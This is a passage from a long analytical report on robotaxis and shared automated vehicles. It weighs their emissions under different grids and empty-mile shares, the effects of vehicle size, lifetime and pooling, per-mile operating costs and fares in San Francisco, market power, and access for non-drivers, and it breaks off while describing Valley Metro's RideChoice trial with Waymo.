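The table scales their totals so that an all-petrol, unshared fleet equals 100. "Smart" charging means cars charge whenever electricity is cheapest during the day, rather than when drivers now use public chargers.

| | No SAVs | SAVs, fewer empty miles | SAVs, more empty miles |
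|---|---|---|---|
| All petrol | 100 | 102 | 128 |
| Electric, current grid | 28 | 29 | 37 |
| Electric, current grid, smart charging | 20 | 21 | 26 |
| Electric, largely renewable grid | 12 | 13 | 16 |
| Electric, largely renewable grid, smart charging | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Switching to electric cars on the current grid cuts emissions by 72 percent without SAVs and by 63 to 71 percent with them. Li and Jenn report the latter range as their main result. In every row, emissions are at least slightly higher with SAVs than without them for the same type of car. The scenarios add at most 20 percent empty driving, far less than Waymo has recorded, so a fleet that drove empty as much as today's robotaxis would emit more than these estimates.

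Smart charging cuts emissions considerably, and it should be easier for fleets than for households because one company decides when every car charges. But it also works with cars that people drive. Li and Jenn found that disadvantaged communities would get about 15 percent less improvement in air quality than better-off areas, and they note that local pollution from charging depends on where fossil-fuel power plants are.

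### Matching the car to the party

Only one part of Greenblatt and Saxena's result depends on sharing, and that is "right-sizing", or sending a small car for a small party. They calculated from a 2009 travel survey that 62 percent of American vehicle miles were driven with one person aboard and 25 percent with two. They modelled one-seat and two-seat electric cars by starting from the Nissan Leaf and cutting width, weight, power and battery. The one-seater used 47 percent as much energy as the average electric car or light truck, and the two-seater 56 percent. Across all trips, including those that need a large vehicle, energy use fell to 55 percent of that average.

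According to Berkeley Lab, almost half of the total saving comes from using smaller taxis. Greenblatt and Saxena estimate that these robotaxis would emit 63 to 82 percent less per mile than a 2030 hybrid. Since the smaller taxis emit 55 percent as much as full-size ones, a full-size electric taxi would emit 33 to 67 percent less than the hybrid. A private electric car of the same size would save as much per mile.

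Robotaxi companies have mostly not taken this step. Waymo sends the same full-size car to a lone rider as to a family of four. Tesla's two-seat Cybercab, unveiled in 2024, is closer to the idea. In the worked example, cutting the energy used for driving to 55 percent of its original level, with the computers' energy use unchanged, would lower the robotaxi's emissions from 165 grams to about 101. That is lower than the figure for a lone driver in an electric car, but not lower than the figure for an electric car carrying 1.5 people.

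A mixed fleet can drive more empty miles, because the nearest free car may be too small for the party and a bigger one must come from further away. Wadud, MacKenzie and Leiby (2016) note in *Help or hindrance?* that people also need larger cars to carry luggage, fit child seats and tow things, and tend to want them at the same times, such as summer weekends. They estimate the saving from a mixed fleet at 21 percent if it used car models already on sale, and 45 percent with a new single-seat vehicle twice as economical as a compact car.

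Pooling also saves less energy when cars are small. Two strangers who share a full-size car use 50 percent less energy than they would in separate ones, before any detour, compared with 40 percent less when they share a two-seater instead of taking two one-seaters. Berkeley Lab reports that shifting a tenth of one-person rides to two-person rides would cut the whole fleet's energy use by only 2.5 percent.

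Cars may not get smaller, since people who can sleep or work on the road may want bigger ones. Greenblatt and Saxena tested a case in which every party rode in a vehicle two sizes larger than it needed, and energy use rose by 68 percent. Larger vehicles can also lose much of the emissions savings from electric drive. Electrify News reports an emissions footprint of 424 grams a mile for Rivian's R1T, an electric pickup, including manufacturing and charging.

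### Smoother driving and onboard computers

Wadud and colleagues went through the ways in which automation could change the energy that road vehicles use in the United States, assuming that nearly every vehicle was automated. Their estimates for cars, which are mostly based on petrol engines, are these:

| Change | Effect on energy use | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Smoother driving | 0 to −20% | Automation, or a driver who follows advice |
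| Driving in close convoys on highways | −3% to −25% | Automation |
| Less congestion | −2% to −4% | Automation of much of the traffic |
| Less powerful engines | −5% to −23% | Buyers who no longer care about acceleration |
| Lighter cars, once crashes are rare | −5% to −23% | Automation of nearly all traffic |
| Cars matched to the party | −21% to −45% | A shared fleet |
| Paying by the trip instead of owning a car | 0 to −20% | Sharing |
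| Faster highway driving | +7% to +22% | Automation, and no speed limits |
| More equipment for comfort | up to +11% | Buyers' tastes |
| More travel because time in the car costs less | +4% to +60% | Automation |
| Travel by people who drive little or not at all | +2% to +10% | Automation |

Few of the energy savings that depend on automation apply to a robotaxi in city traffic. Convoys save energy by cutting air resistance, which matters mainly at highway speeds. Lighter cars and less congestion will be possible only once most other vehicles are automated too.

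Smoother driving is available now, but it saves less energy in an electric car. A petrol car loses energy each time it brakes, while hybrids and electric cars recover some of it. Wadud and colleagues cite work in which ideal driving saved up to 34 percent of the fuel used on a real trip in a Renault Clio, but only 10 percent in a Toyota Prius hybrid. The Clio's saving fell to 15 percent when the car had to keep a safe distance from others. Gentler driving can also slow the traffic behind, and some researchers found that fuel use across the road network then stayed the same or rose.

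*Carbon Trade-Offs of Autonomous Vehicles in Transportation Systems* (Qu, Sperling and Li, 2026) puts the possible saving in optimal traffic at 10 to 20 percent, but describes the saving from early automated vehicles as limited.

The self-driving equipment uses electricity whenever it is on, so its cost per mile depends on speed:

**Extra energy per mile = power of the equipment / speed**

If the computers and sensors draw one kilowatt, an illustrative figure, they add 0.05 kWh per mile at 20 miles an hour, the amount added in the worked example. They add 0.10 kWh per mile in heavy traffic at 10 miles an hour and less than 0.02 on a highway at 60. A car that waits ten minutes for its next request with everything running uses about as much electricity as it would driving half a mile.

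At city speeds, the one kilowatt used by the automated driving system adds about 17 percent to an electric car's energy use, and smoother driving would have to save nearly that much to offset the increase. On present evidence, it is safest to assume that the increase and the savings roughly cancel. More efficient chips could change this, since automated driving does not inherently require one kilowatt.

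Wadud and colleagues combined their estimates into four scenarios, leaving out any switch to electric cars. Energy use by road vehicles falls by about 45 percent in the best scenario and 9 percent in a moderate one, stays about the same in one where all the effects are strong, and more than doubles in the worst, which they consider highly unlikely. The best scenario assumes automation that still needs a person ready to take over, which keeps people from travelling much more. Yet it also includes the full 45 percent saving from matching each car's size to the number of people travelling, which Wadud and colleagues say may need a fleet of cars that deliver themselves. These two assumptions seem hard to reconcile, and without the small cars, energy use by passenger cars in that scenario would be 1.8 times as high.

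### Building the cars

Making a car produces emissions, and making an electric one produces more because of the battery. The International Council on Clean Transportation's *Life-Cycle Greenhouse Gas Emissions of U.S. Sedans and SUVs* (2024) cites an estimate by Argonne National Laboratory that an electric car with a 300-mile range emits nearly 60 percent less than a petrol car over its life, including the emissions from making the car, the battery and the fuel. In the worked example, counting only emissions from driving gives a 72 percent cut.

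Hawkins and Kockelman conclude that a smaller fleet does not cut the emissions from building cars, because cars in constant use wear out sooner. They expect a pooled SAV to drive about 100,000 miles a year. If it lasts 200,000 miles, the operator replaces it every two years, while a household that drives 10,200 miles a year keeps its car for 15 years or more. They add that faster replacement puts newer and more efficient models on the road sooner.

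On these figures, sharing could slightly reduce manufacturing emissions per mile. A private car driven 10,200 miles a year for 15 years covers 153,000 miles and is scrapped because of its age before it wears out. A shared car spreads its manufacturing emissions over about 30 percent more miles. If a quarter of its miles are empty, however, it must drive 33 percent farther to provide the same passenger travel, which cancels the saving.

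*Autonomous vehicles*, by the innovation agency Connected Places Catapult, reaches a similar answer for Great Britain. It assumed that every car was electric and lasted 150,000 kilometres or 14 years, whichever came first. Robotaxis carrying one party at a time cut emissions slightly, because they always reached 150,000 kilometres before 14 years. The result was very sensitive to empty miles and to how clean the grid was, and robotaxis could emit more than private cars. Combining two parties' trips cut emissions in every case the agency tried. The modelled number of cars in Britain fell from 31 million to 2 million, which freed land for other uses but saved little carbon by itself.

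Both calculations assume that a car lasts for a fixed distance, but cars driven more each year tend to cover more distance before they are scrapped. Morfeldt and Johansson (2022), in *Impacts of shared mobility on vehicle lifetimes and on the carbon footprint*, studied cars that Swedish owners scrapped between 2014 and 2018. Cars driven less than 10,000 kilometres a year lasted 19 years on average, and those driven more than 90,000 kilometres lasted 3.9 years. Cars driven 1 percent more each year lasted about 0.65 percent less time, so they covered about 0.35 percent more distance in total.

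For a car that drives ten times as far each year, this gives about 2.2 times the lifetime distance and 55 percent less manufacturing carbon per mile. If 44 percent of the miles are empty, the reduction per mile with a passenger shrinks to about 20 percent. Morfeldt and Johansson estimated that shared cars would cut the whole carbon footprint of electric car travel by about 41 percent in 2050 if each replaced ten private ones, and warned that empty travel could turn the cut into an increase. They assume a very clean grid by 2050, so manufacturing makes up most of the remaining footprint, and a 41 percent cut is much smaller in absolute terms than it would be today.

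The Swedish records are almost all for petrol and diesel cars. Electric cars may age differently, particularly their batteries, and few had been scrapped by 2018. Medium and large cars made up most of the hard-driven group, so part of the longer distance may be due to the type of car rather than how it was used.

*Private versus Shared, Automated Electric Vehicles for U.S. Personal Mobility* (Sheppard, Jenn, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2021) gives the most favourable estimate for shared fleets. It simulated a United States in which every personal trip was electric. Private electric cars cut emissions by 46 percent compared with petrol cars, or 49 percent with controlled charging. A shared automated fleet 9 percent the size of today's cut them by 70 percent, mainly because fewer vehicles had to be built.

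For that to hold, shared cars must either cover many more miles over their lifetimes than private ones or take less carbon to build. Smaller batteries would reduce manufacturing emissions, about half of which Connected Places Catapult attributes to the battery in an electric car. StreetLight Data's *How Shared Automated Electric Vehicles Can Streamline Future Mobility*, a summary by the research team, describes city fleets of cars with ranges of only 75 and 150 miles. A fleet can manage with short ranges because it can send another car while one charges, but the rejected trips in Tang and colleagues' study suggest that some riders would be turned away.

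According to the summary, empty miles could also fall below 15 percent in most areas if SAVs served most trips, from around 40 percent in many fleets at the time. At Waymo's 44 percent, the fleet would drive about 52 percent further than at 15 percent to carry the same passengers. If all its emissions rose in proportion, its emissions cut would shrink from 70 percent to about 54 percent, close to the 49 percent for private electric cars. The advantage over private electric cars therefore depends on the fleet being large enough to bring the empty share down.

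*Rebound effects undermine carbon footprint reduction potential of autonomous electric vehicles* describes an earlier estimate in which automated cars had a larger carbon footprint than petrol, hybrid and ordinary electric cars. Automated cars had extra electronics, needed a bigger battery to power them, and were driven more, which wore the battery out sooner. The estimate left out recycling at the end of the car's life, which could offset some of the emissions.

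### Pooling and extra travel

Simulations suggest that pooling could cut emissions further, though by less than electric drive. Tang and colleagues found that pooled fleets had 15 to 25 percent lower carbon intensity than private vehicles. Hawkins and Kockelman cite simulations with cuts of up to 20 percent. Both results depend on riders agreeing to share with strangers, which most Uber and Lyft customers did not do.

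Argonne National Laboratory's *Shared Connected and Automated Vehicles Enable High System Efficiency* (2021) models the Chicago region with different levels of sharing and automation. In the model, energy use fell by about 20 percent when sharing was high and automation was low, and rose by about as much when automation was high and sharing was low. Miles driven rose by up to 25 percent when half of vehicles were highly automated private cars. In the same automated future, wide use of shared rides cut miles driven by 18 percent.

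*Three Revolutions in Urban Transportation* (Fulton, Mason and Meroux, 2017) made the same comparison for the world's cities up to 2050, with electrification, automation and shared trips as the three revolutions. It estimated that automation alone, with petrol engines and no shared trips, would raise driving by 15 to 20 percent. More efficient driving would offset some or all of the added emissions, but CO2 would not fall. Adding electric cars would cut emissions substantially, mostly after 2030, if power stations became much cleaner. With all three, CO2 would be more than 80 percent lower than under current trends, and about half the level reached with electrification and automation alone.

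Shared cars account for only part of that last step. The average number of people in a ride-hailed vehicle rises by 30 to 40 percent in the scenario, which would cut the vehicle miles needed for the same travel by about a quarter, but car travel falls by well over half. The rest must come from the scenario's other changes, including compact cities, better public transport and more walking and cycling, which governments could pursue without automated cars.

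Extra travel adds less to emissions when cars are electric. Households in the Sacramento chauffeur experiment drove about 60 percent more. With that increase, a private electric car would emit roughly 178 grams for each mile its owner used to drive, compared with 400 for petrol. Greenblatt and Saxena considered a more extreme case, in which extra miles, higher speeds and larger vehicles together raised energy use fivefold. Their robotaxis still emitted 38 to 69 percent less than 2014 petrol cars. Compared with a 2030 hybrid, they emitted 8 percent less on the cleanest grid and, by the same arithmetic, about 85 percent more on the dirtiest.

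## Fares, operating costs and affordability

In the spring of 2026, people in San Francisco were paying more for a Waymo than for an Uber. Proponents of robotaxis argue that fares will fall because automated vehicles eliminate the driver, the largest cost of a taxi ride, and competition will make operators pass the saving on to riders. They expect that hiring a car for every trip will eventually cost less than owning one.

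### How much of a fare pays the driver

New York drivers receive about 75 to 80 percent of an Uber or Lyft fare before tips and taxes, according to city data that Smith and Wansley cite. Drivers also have to use that money to buy, clean and maintain the car and cover some of its insurance, and a robotaxi operator still has those expenses.

Uber's average price in San Francisco was $17.47 at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times*. At New York's rates, the driver would receive about $13.50 of that, or roughly four-fifths. If the ride is 3.8 miles long, like the average Waymo ride in California, and the driver's car is empty for 40 percent of its miles, the car drives 6.3 miles for the fare. At 70 cents a mile, that costs about $4.40, which leaves roughly $9, or half the fare, for the driver's work.

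Automation could save the whole $9 only if nobody took over the driver's work. Robotaxi companies employ people to charge, clean and repair the cars, to help passengers and police officers remotely, and to fetch cars that get stuck. Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors has since closed, had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle in late 2023, and its cars needed remote help every four to five miles. In February 2026 Waymo was asking DoorDash couriers to shut car doors that passengers had left open. Smith and Wansley call the labour saving "hypothetical" for now, citing a 2024 study by Kaplan and colleagues that found robotaxi labour costs to be far higher than earlier estimates.

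Robotaxis also have to compete with low-cost human drivers. Smith and Wansley note that American ride-hailing drivers may earn less than the minimum wage after expenses, and that they load luggage as well. Their earnings may fall further, and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, reports data from the firm Gridwise showing that Los Angeles drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. If drivers accept lower pay to keep working, robotaxis will have to undercut a lower price.

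### Building up the cost of a paid mile

Smith and Wansley divide a robotaxi company's costs into the fixed cost of developing the driving system and the variable costs of each new city, car and mile. A city needs maps, depots and local staff. Depots are expensive because the operator wants them near the busiest districts, where land costs most. Uber drivers, by contrast, park at home and pay for the drive into town.

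Only miles with a passenger earn money, so they have to cover the empty ones too:

**Cost per paid mile = cost per mile driven / (1 − empty share)**

In the example below, a car drives 60,000 miles a year, or about 165 a day, somewhat less than the cars in Fagnant and Kockelman's simulation. If it drives 44 percent of those miles without a passenger, as cars do today, it carries passengers for 33,600 miles a year, enough for about 24 rides of 3.8 miles a day.

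Social Capital, an investment firm, puts the price of a Waymo vehicle at $75,000 to $120,000. The example uses $100,000, spread over the 200,000-mile life that Hawkins and Kockelman consider for an SAV. The vehicle uses 0.35 kWh of electricity a mile, as in the emissions example. The remaining inputs are assumptions: $60,000 a year for each worker, 20 cents per kWh, and 10 cents a mile each for repairs, insurance and depots.

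The three columns differ in staffing and vehicle cost. The early fleet has Cruise's 1.5 workers per car, the leaner fleet has one worker for every two cars, and the cheap fleet has one worker for every five cars and a $30,000 vehicle. Baidu has said its robotaxis cost less than that to make. Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu*, an investment research page, notes that tariffs and other restrictions keep American operators from getting the cheap Chinese parts.

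| Dollars per mile driven | Early fleet | Leaner fleet | Cheap fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, sensors and computers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Staff, including cleaning and remote help | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Electricity | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Repairs, tyres and supplies | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Insurance | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Depots | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Total per mile driven** | **2.37** | **1.37** | **0.72** |
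| **Per paid mile, 44% empty** | **4.23** | **2.45** | **1.29** |
| Per paid mile, 25% empty | 3.16 | 1.83 | 0.96 |
| 3.8-mile ride, 44% empty | 16.08 | 9.30 | 4.89 |

Staffing affects the cost per mile more than the price of the car does. Moving from the early fleet's staffing to the leaner fleet's saves a dollar per mile, while replacing a $100,000 car with a $30,000 one saves 35 cents. Cruise's staffing ratio came from a small fleet under heavy scrutiny. Waymo's is probably lower today, but robotaxi companies do not publish their ratios.

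Empty miles add $1.86 to the cost of each paid mile in the early fleet and 57 cents in the cheap one. Parking the car between rides would recover only part of this, because it saves on wear, electricity, repairs and some insurance but leaves yearly staff and depot costs unchanged. To get the full saving, the operator has to fill the time with another paying passenger.

*Regulating TNCs* (2019) compares a company that owns AVs with one that uses human drivers. It puts the cost of a driver with a car at $55,000 a year and considers AVs unlikely to be viable except in subsidised niches. In one example, a robotaxi costs $142,000 a year in an early fleet, $82,000 in a leaner one and $43,000 in a cheap one. A robotaxi can work day and night. If it does the work of two drivers, who would cost $110,000 a year, it saves money in the leaner fleet but not in the early one.

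The table leaves out engineering, on which each of the big American companies has spent billions. Sacra estimates that Waymo drives about 20 million miles a month. At that mileage, every $1 billion of annual engineering spending adds about $4.20 per mile driven, or $7.40 per paid mile, which is more than all the costs listed for the early fleet combined. This cost per mile falls as the fleet drives more, but at today's scale a company can lose money even when fares cover the cost of running its cars.

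### What forecasters expected

In 2013, Lawrence Burns, a former head of research at General Motors, and colleagues at Columbia University estimated that a shared automated car in Ann Arbor would cost 41 cents a mile. Bösch, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Cost-based analysis of autonomous mobility services*, estimated that automation would cut the cost of a Swiss city taxi from 2.73 francs per passenger-kilometre to 0.41, slightly below the 0.48 of a private car. They also found that cleaning, which earlier work had neglected, was one of a shared fleet's largest costs.

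Nunes and Hernandez (2020), in *Autonomous taxis & public health*, were much less hopeful, estimating $1.58 to $6.01 a mile for San Francisco, compared with 72 cents for an older car that its owner drives. Dividing Waymo's average fare around the end of 2025 by the length of its average California ride gives about $5.20 a mile, which is within their range and about nine times Burns's 41 cents, once that is adjusted for inflation. The $5.20 is a rough figure, because the fares come from searches in one region and the distance from rides across the state.

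Later forecasts have pushed back their target dates but are almost as optimistic. Social Capital says that a mile in a personally owned car has cost about $1.10 since 1934, adjusted for inflation, and cites a projection that autonomy will cut this to 25 cents by 2035. In the cost table, electricity, repairs, insurance and depots come to 37 cents per mile driven, so reaching 25 cents per paid mile would require large savings on those and almost no spending on cars or staff.

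S&P Global's forecast, which implies about $1.30 a mile, looks more achievable. It almost matches the cheap fleet's cost per mile at today's share of empty miles, though that cost excludes profit and engineering.

Kunde (2026), in *Robotaxis*, reports that the consultancy McKinsey expects robotaxis to bring in up to $430 billion in 2035. At a fare of $1.30 a mile, that revenue would pay for about 330 billion miles, a tenth of the distance Americans now drive. At $5.20 a mile, it would pay for about 83 billion miles.

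### What riders pay

Obi (2026), whose app compares ride-hailing prices, collected fares in the San Francisco area from late November 2025 to 1 January 2026. Axios reports that the study covered nearly 95,000 rides. Obi checked prices again between 1 March and 14 April. It gives those results as percentage changes since December, so the last column of the table applies the changes to the earlier averages.

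| | Median, Dec. 2025 | Average, Dec. 2025 | Change by Mar.–Apr. 2026 | Implied average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, with a safety monitor | $7.39 | $8.17 | +41% | $11.52 |
| Lyft | $12.99 | $15.47 | +12% | $17.33 |
| Uber | $14.94 | $17.47 | +5% | $18.34 |
| Waymo | $17.25 | $19.69 | +18% | $23.23 |

In Obi's earlier study, published in June 2025, a Waymo ride cost 30 to 40 percent more than an Uber or Lyft. By December the gap had narrowed to between 12 and 27 percent, because Waymo had cut its prices and the other two had raised theirs. Sherwood News reported that the premium had nearly disappeared on longer trips. By April, based on implied average fares, the gap had widened again to 27 percent over Uber and 34 percent over Lyft, although some people had taken the earlier narrowing as the start of the long-promised fall in fares.

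Average fares also depend on how far people travel. Obi notes that Uber's and Lyft's prices per mile fell slightly even as their average ride became more expensive, because they carried more of the long trips. Longer rides may also explain part of Waymo's 18 percent, but Obi's release does not give Waymo's price per mile.

A Waymo ride does not necessarily cost $23 to provide. Based on the figures in the cost table, a fare of about $5.20 a mile would cover the running costs of even the early fleet, with a dollar a mile left over. Waymo sets fares by what people will pay for a limited number of cars. Obi's survey found that customers will pay more for the novelty of a robotaxi, and with a fixed fleet a lower fare would mainly make people wait longer. Running costs could therefore fall for some time before fares do.

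Tesla's low fares are even weaker evidence of operating costs. In December its San Francisco cars still carried a paid human safety monitor, so the low fares did not come from removing the driver. Axios suggests that Tesla was probably subsidising rides to establish itself, as Uber and Lyft once did, though cars with fewer sensors may also be cheaper to run. Tesla had about 156 vehicles, compared with roughly 1,000 for Waymo, and its customers waited longer. Obi's chief executive, Ashwini Anburajan, told Sherwood News that Tesla could not sustain such waits if it wanted to compete. As the service grew, its prices varied much more, with daily averages ranging from about $8 to more than $14.

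Zoox also based its prices on what riders would pay. When it began charging in Las Vegas in August 2026, it matched the "comfort" tier of other services, which usually costs 20 to 40 percent more than a standard ride, according to Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver*. However, Zoox riders don't have to pay a tip.

Chinese fares have been far lower. Press reports from Wuhan in 2024 put a ten-kilometre Apollo Go ride at 4 to 16 yuan, compared with 18 to 30 yuan for a ride-hailing car with a driver. At 16 yuan, the fare is about 35 cents a mile. Baidu pays less than American companies for both cars and staff, but it was also offering discounts to attract riders, so the Wuhan fares are better evidence of what a company will charge to win a market than of what a ride costs to provide there.

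### Hiring a ride instead of owning a car

Whether a robotaxi is cheaper than a car depends on how far the household drives. Most of the cost of a car is fixed. Its owner pays for depreciation, insurance and registration even if it stays in the garage, then a small amount for each mile. The cost of using robotaxis grows with every mile. The two are equal at this distance:

**Break-even miles = fixed yearly cost of the car / (robotaxi fare per mile − running cost per mile)**

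The robotaxi is cheaper below that distance. The table uses round assumed costs for three kinds of car and two fares, Waymo's $5.20 a mile and the forecast $1.30. The last column shows how far the fare would have to fall to match the cost of a car driven 10,200 miles a year, the household average that Hawkins and Kockelman use, or a second car driven 5,000 miles.

| | Fixed cost per year | Running cost per mile | Robotaxi wins below, at $5.20 | Robotaxi wins below, at $1.30 | Fare that matches the car |
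|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New car | $8,000 | $0.20 | 1,600 miles | 7,300 miles | $0.98 |
| Old used car | $3,000 | $0.30 | 600 miles | 3,000 miles | $0.59 |
| Second household car | $4,500 | $0.20 | 900 miles | 4,100 miles | $1.10 |

At today's fares, replacing a car with robotaxis saves money only for someone who hardly drives. A household that drives its second car 3,000 miles a year spends $5,100 on it and would spend $15,600 on Waymo rides over the same distance. At $1.30 a mile, the rides would cost $3,900, so the household would save $1,200 a year by selling the car.

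Households are therefore most likely to give up a second car first, since they drive it fewer miles and still have another car for holidays and bulky shopping. Households that already rely on an old car are the hardest to attract on price. Even the cheap fleet, at a 25 percent empty share, costs 96 cents per paid mile before any profit, well above the 59 cents that would match the cost of an old car.

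Parking at $20 a day for 250 days a year adds $5,000 to a commuter's fixed cost of owning a new car. A robotaxi at $1.30 a mile is then cheaper for anyone who drives less than about 11,800 miles a year. People who live and work in city centres could therefore give up their cars at fares that would be too high to justify it in a suburb.

Smith and Wansley expect that for a while it may be cheaper to buy and drive an older car than to pay for the same travel by robotaxi, but they point out that some people cannot afford even an older car. They compare these people to bus riders who buy single tickets because they cannot pay for a monthly pass all at once, even though the pass is cheaper. Robotaxi riders have no purchase price, loan or sudden repair bill to pay, which can matter more than the price per mile to someone who needs a car only a few times a month.

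The comparison is much less favourable to robotaxis for a household that already has a car. The household pays for depreciation and insurance whether or not it uses the car for a given trip, so driving costs it only about 20 cents more per mile. Operators have to persuade such households to sell a car, and households will do so only if they can count on a ride whenever they need one, including during the morning rush hour.

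### Cars bought for rush hour

Rush-hour rides are expensive to provide because a car bought for rush hour stands idle for most of the day. Smith and Wansley expect a profit-maximizing operator to buy fewer cars than it needs to meet peak demand, charge more at busy times, and perhaps deliver parcels at quiet times.

Suppose the operator buys an extra $100,000 car and uses it only in weekday rush hours. It is driven so little that it ages before it wears out, so assume it lasts five years. The car then costs $20,000 a year, plus $6,000 for depot space. If it carries two commuters each morning and two each evening, 250 days a year, these costs come to $26 for each of its 1,000 annual rides. For a car that is busy all day and gives 24 rides a day, they come to about $4 per ride.

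A 15-mile commute at $1.30 a mile earns $19.50, less than the $26 that the car costs per ride. A $30,000 car would lower that cost to $12, but if it drives back empty for the next commuter, electricity, repairs and insurance for the 30 miles add $8, leaving nothing for staff. A fare of $1.30 a mile is therefore plausible for an evening trip to a restaurant, but much less so for the journey to work. Commuters will probably pay a surcharge, wait longer or keep their cars.

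Uber's drivers bring their own cars and take them home again, whereas a robotaxi company has to buy its fleet in advance. *Why Uber's Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (Maryland Smith Research, 2026) summarises a paper by Noh, Tunca and Xu on this difference. A platform like Uber can attract more drivers by letting them keep more of each fare. In a price war the platform earns less, but a robotaxi company can lose the money it put into its fleet. The researchers conclude that the platform usually has better revenue potential unless robotaxis have very large cost savings, which they do not have yet.

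Their study concerns competition in general, not commuting, but the advantage it describes should be greatest at rush hour, when the number of cars needed changes fastest. The researchers also found that when a robotaxi company enters with low fares and the platforms match them, more people want rides, and in many of the cases they modelled, congestion increases and customers wait longer.

Like the platforms, robotaxi companies could use cars they don't own. *Sharing economy in the era of full automation* (2026) models a company that serves most requests with its own AVs and rents privately owned ones in some periods. The model first calculates the best service the company could provide with its own fleet, then identifies the requests left unserved. A private AV can serve one of these if it has time to reach the passenger, complete the trip and return before its owner needs it. Renting can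 reduce the company's total cost under certain conditions. Tesla proposed a similar network in 2016.

Many private AVs would be available to rent even at rush hour, when most household cars are parked. Their owners would want payment for the wear, the dirt and the risk of not having the car back in time, and the car would drive empty to and from each rental. Private AVs also cannot be rented out until people can buy them.

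### Competition and market power

Riders need a choice of companies if fares are to fall with costs. In some respects they had a good choice in 2026. Axios' *Mobility's new Big Three* (2026) describes Waymo, Tesla and Uber as the emerging leaders of American mobility, replacing General Motors, Ford and Chrysler, with many well-funded start-ups behind them. Waymo had 22 percent of the ride-hailing trips that began and ended in San Francisco in late 2025, according to figures Smith and Wansley cite. A company with that share cannot raise its fares much without losing riders to Uber.

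Smith and Wansley doubt that this will last. A new company has to spend billions on a driving system before it carries any passengers. The company with the most requests in a city also has the shortest empty drives between trips, so it can charge less than a smaller rival and still earn more. Ride-hailing has much lower entry costs, yet it is already a duopoly of Uber and Lyft in most American cities.

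Uber and Lyft are limited in what they can charge at present because many of their customers could drive, call a taxi or take a bus instead. If cheap robotaxis lead people to sell their cars and cities to cut bus routes, customers will have fewer alternatives, and the company that remains can raise its fares. Suppose a household saved $1,200 by selling its second car and travelling 3,000 miles by robotaxi at $1.30 a mile. If the fare then rose to $1.90, the same travel would cost $600 more than the car had. The household could buy another car, which limits how far fares can rise, but a household that could never afford a car would not have that option.

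Waymo and Uber are already partners as well as competitors. In Atlanta and Austin, riders can hail a Waymo only through Uber's app, and Uber cleans, repairs and stores the cars. Waymo has also begun selling a $29.99 monthly subscription that includes priority matching, free cancellations and a 10 percent credit on rides (Popa, 2026, *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders*). The credit covers the fee once a rider spends $300 a month, about 15 rides at December's average fare. Subscribers have a reason to stop comparing prices with Lyft, and a rival would have to offer a discount larger than the credit to win them back.

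Smith and Wansley would try to keep one company from dominating by letting any qualified company enter the market, banning lock-in contracts, and giving riders one place to reach competing networks, so that a small operator's nearby car would appear beside Waymo's. If competition still fails, they would require fares to be transparent and rider-neutral, so a company could not charge one person more than another for the same trip. They do not propose setting fare levels.

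They would also require robotaxi companies, separately or together, to keep enough cars to serve a city in an emergency. People who have given up their own cars would need another way to evacuate when a hurricane approaches. The emergency cars would sit idle far more than cars bought for rush hour, and either riders or taxpayers would have to pay for them.

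## Access for people who cannot drive or lack good transit

The fare comparisons so far assumed a traveller who could drive instead. Many people can't drive or have no car, and robotaxis might help them most. Access means being able to reach the places one needs, such as a job, a clinic or a shop, without spending too much time or money. It differs from distance travelled, since someone who lives above a pharmacy can get medicine with almost no travel.

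A robotaxi improves a person's access only if four conditions hold. It must come to where the person is when they need it. The person must also be able to get in and get out at the right place, order the ride, which takes a smartphone and an account, and afford the fare.

### How much travel is missing

The Federal Transit Administration estimates that 28 million Americans depend on transit for their daily travel (cited in Zainal and Harper, 2026, *Will Shared Automated Vehicle Services Fill Transit Service Gaps?*). The National Federation of the Blind's *Letter to Senate Commerce, Science, and Technology Committee leaders* puts the number of blind and low-vision Americans at seven million. These groups overlap, and neither figure measures how many trips people go without.

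In 2016 Corey Harper and colleagues used a national travel survey to estimate how much driving would increase if automated vehicles let non-drivers travel as much as drivers of the same age and sex. They made similar assumptions about older drivers and people whose medical conditions limit their travel. Under these assumptions combined, the distance driven would increase by about 14 percent, which the researchers presented as an upper bound.

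The true figure is probably well below that, because many non-drivers have low incomes and could not afford to travel as much as drivers do, and people with painful conditions would find trips tiring even if they didn't have to drive. Wadud and colleagues estimated that such travel would increase energy use by 2 to 10 percent.

A 14 percent rise in vehicle miles would be more than twice the average increase that Naz and Mattingly found. It counts as a drawback in a traffic model because the model adds up vehicle miles and does not account for the purpose of the trips, even though the added travel lets people visit doctors and friends.

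Suppose a woman who cannot drive lives four miles from a clinic. If she currently misses appointments for lack of a ride, a round trip by robotaxi adds about 14 vehicle miles at today's share of empty miles. If a relative drives her there, goes home and returns to fetch her, the relative drives 16 miles, so the robotaxi saves about two miles and frees the relative's afternoon. If the relative waits at the clinic, the robotaxi adds about six miles.

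A ride to an appointment that someone would otherwise miss adds the most traffic but also does the most good. It is probably worth far more than a commuter's extra miles from a more distant suburb, but a per-mile charge applies the same rate to both. Smith and Wansley suggest subsidising travel for people with low incomes, and are more sceptical of subsidising particular places because that could encourage sprawl.

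### The RideChoice trial

Valley Metro, the transit agency for greater Phoenix, runs a programme called RideChoice that subsidises taxi, Uber and Lyft rides for older people and people with disabilities. From September 2019 to March 2020, it also offered some customers rides in Waymo cars. *An Evaluation of the Valley Metro–Waymo Automated Vehicle RideChoice Mobility on Demand* (Stopher, Magassy and colleagues, 2021) assessed the trial for the Federal Transit Administration.

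Customers paid $3 for a Waymo trip of any length within an area of about 100 square miles. The ordinary RideChoice fare was $3 for the first eight miles and $2 for each mile after that, so a 15-mile trip cost $17 by taxi and $3 by Waymo. A safety operator sat in every car. The trial accepted only people who could walk, had a fairly new smartphone and travelled mostly inside the area.

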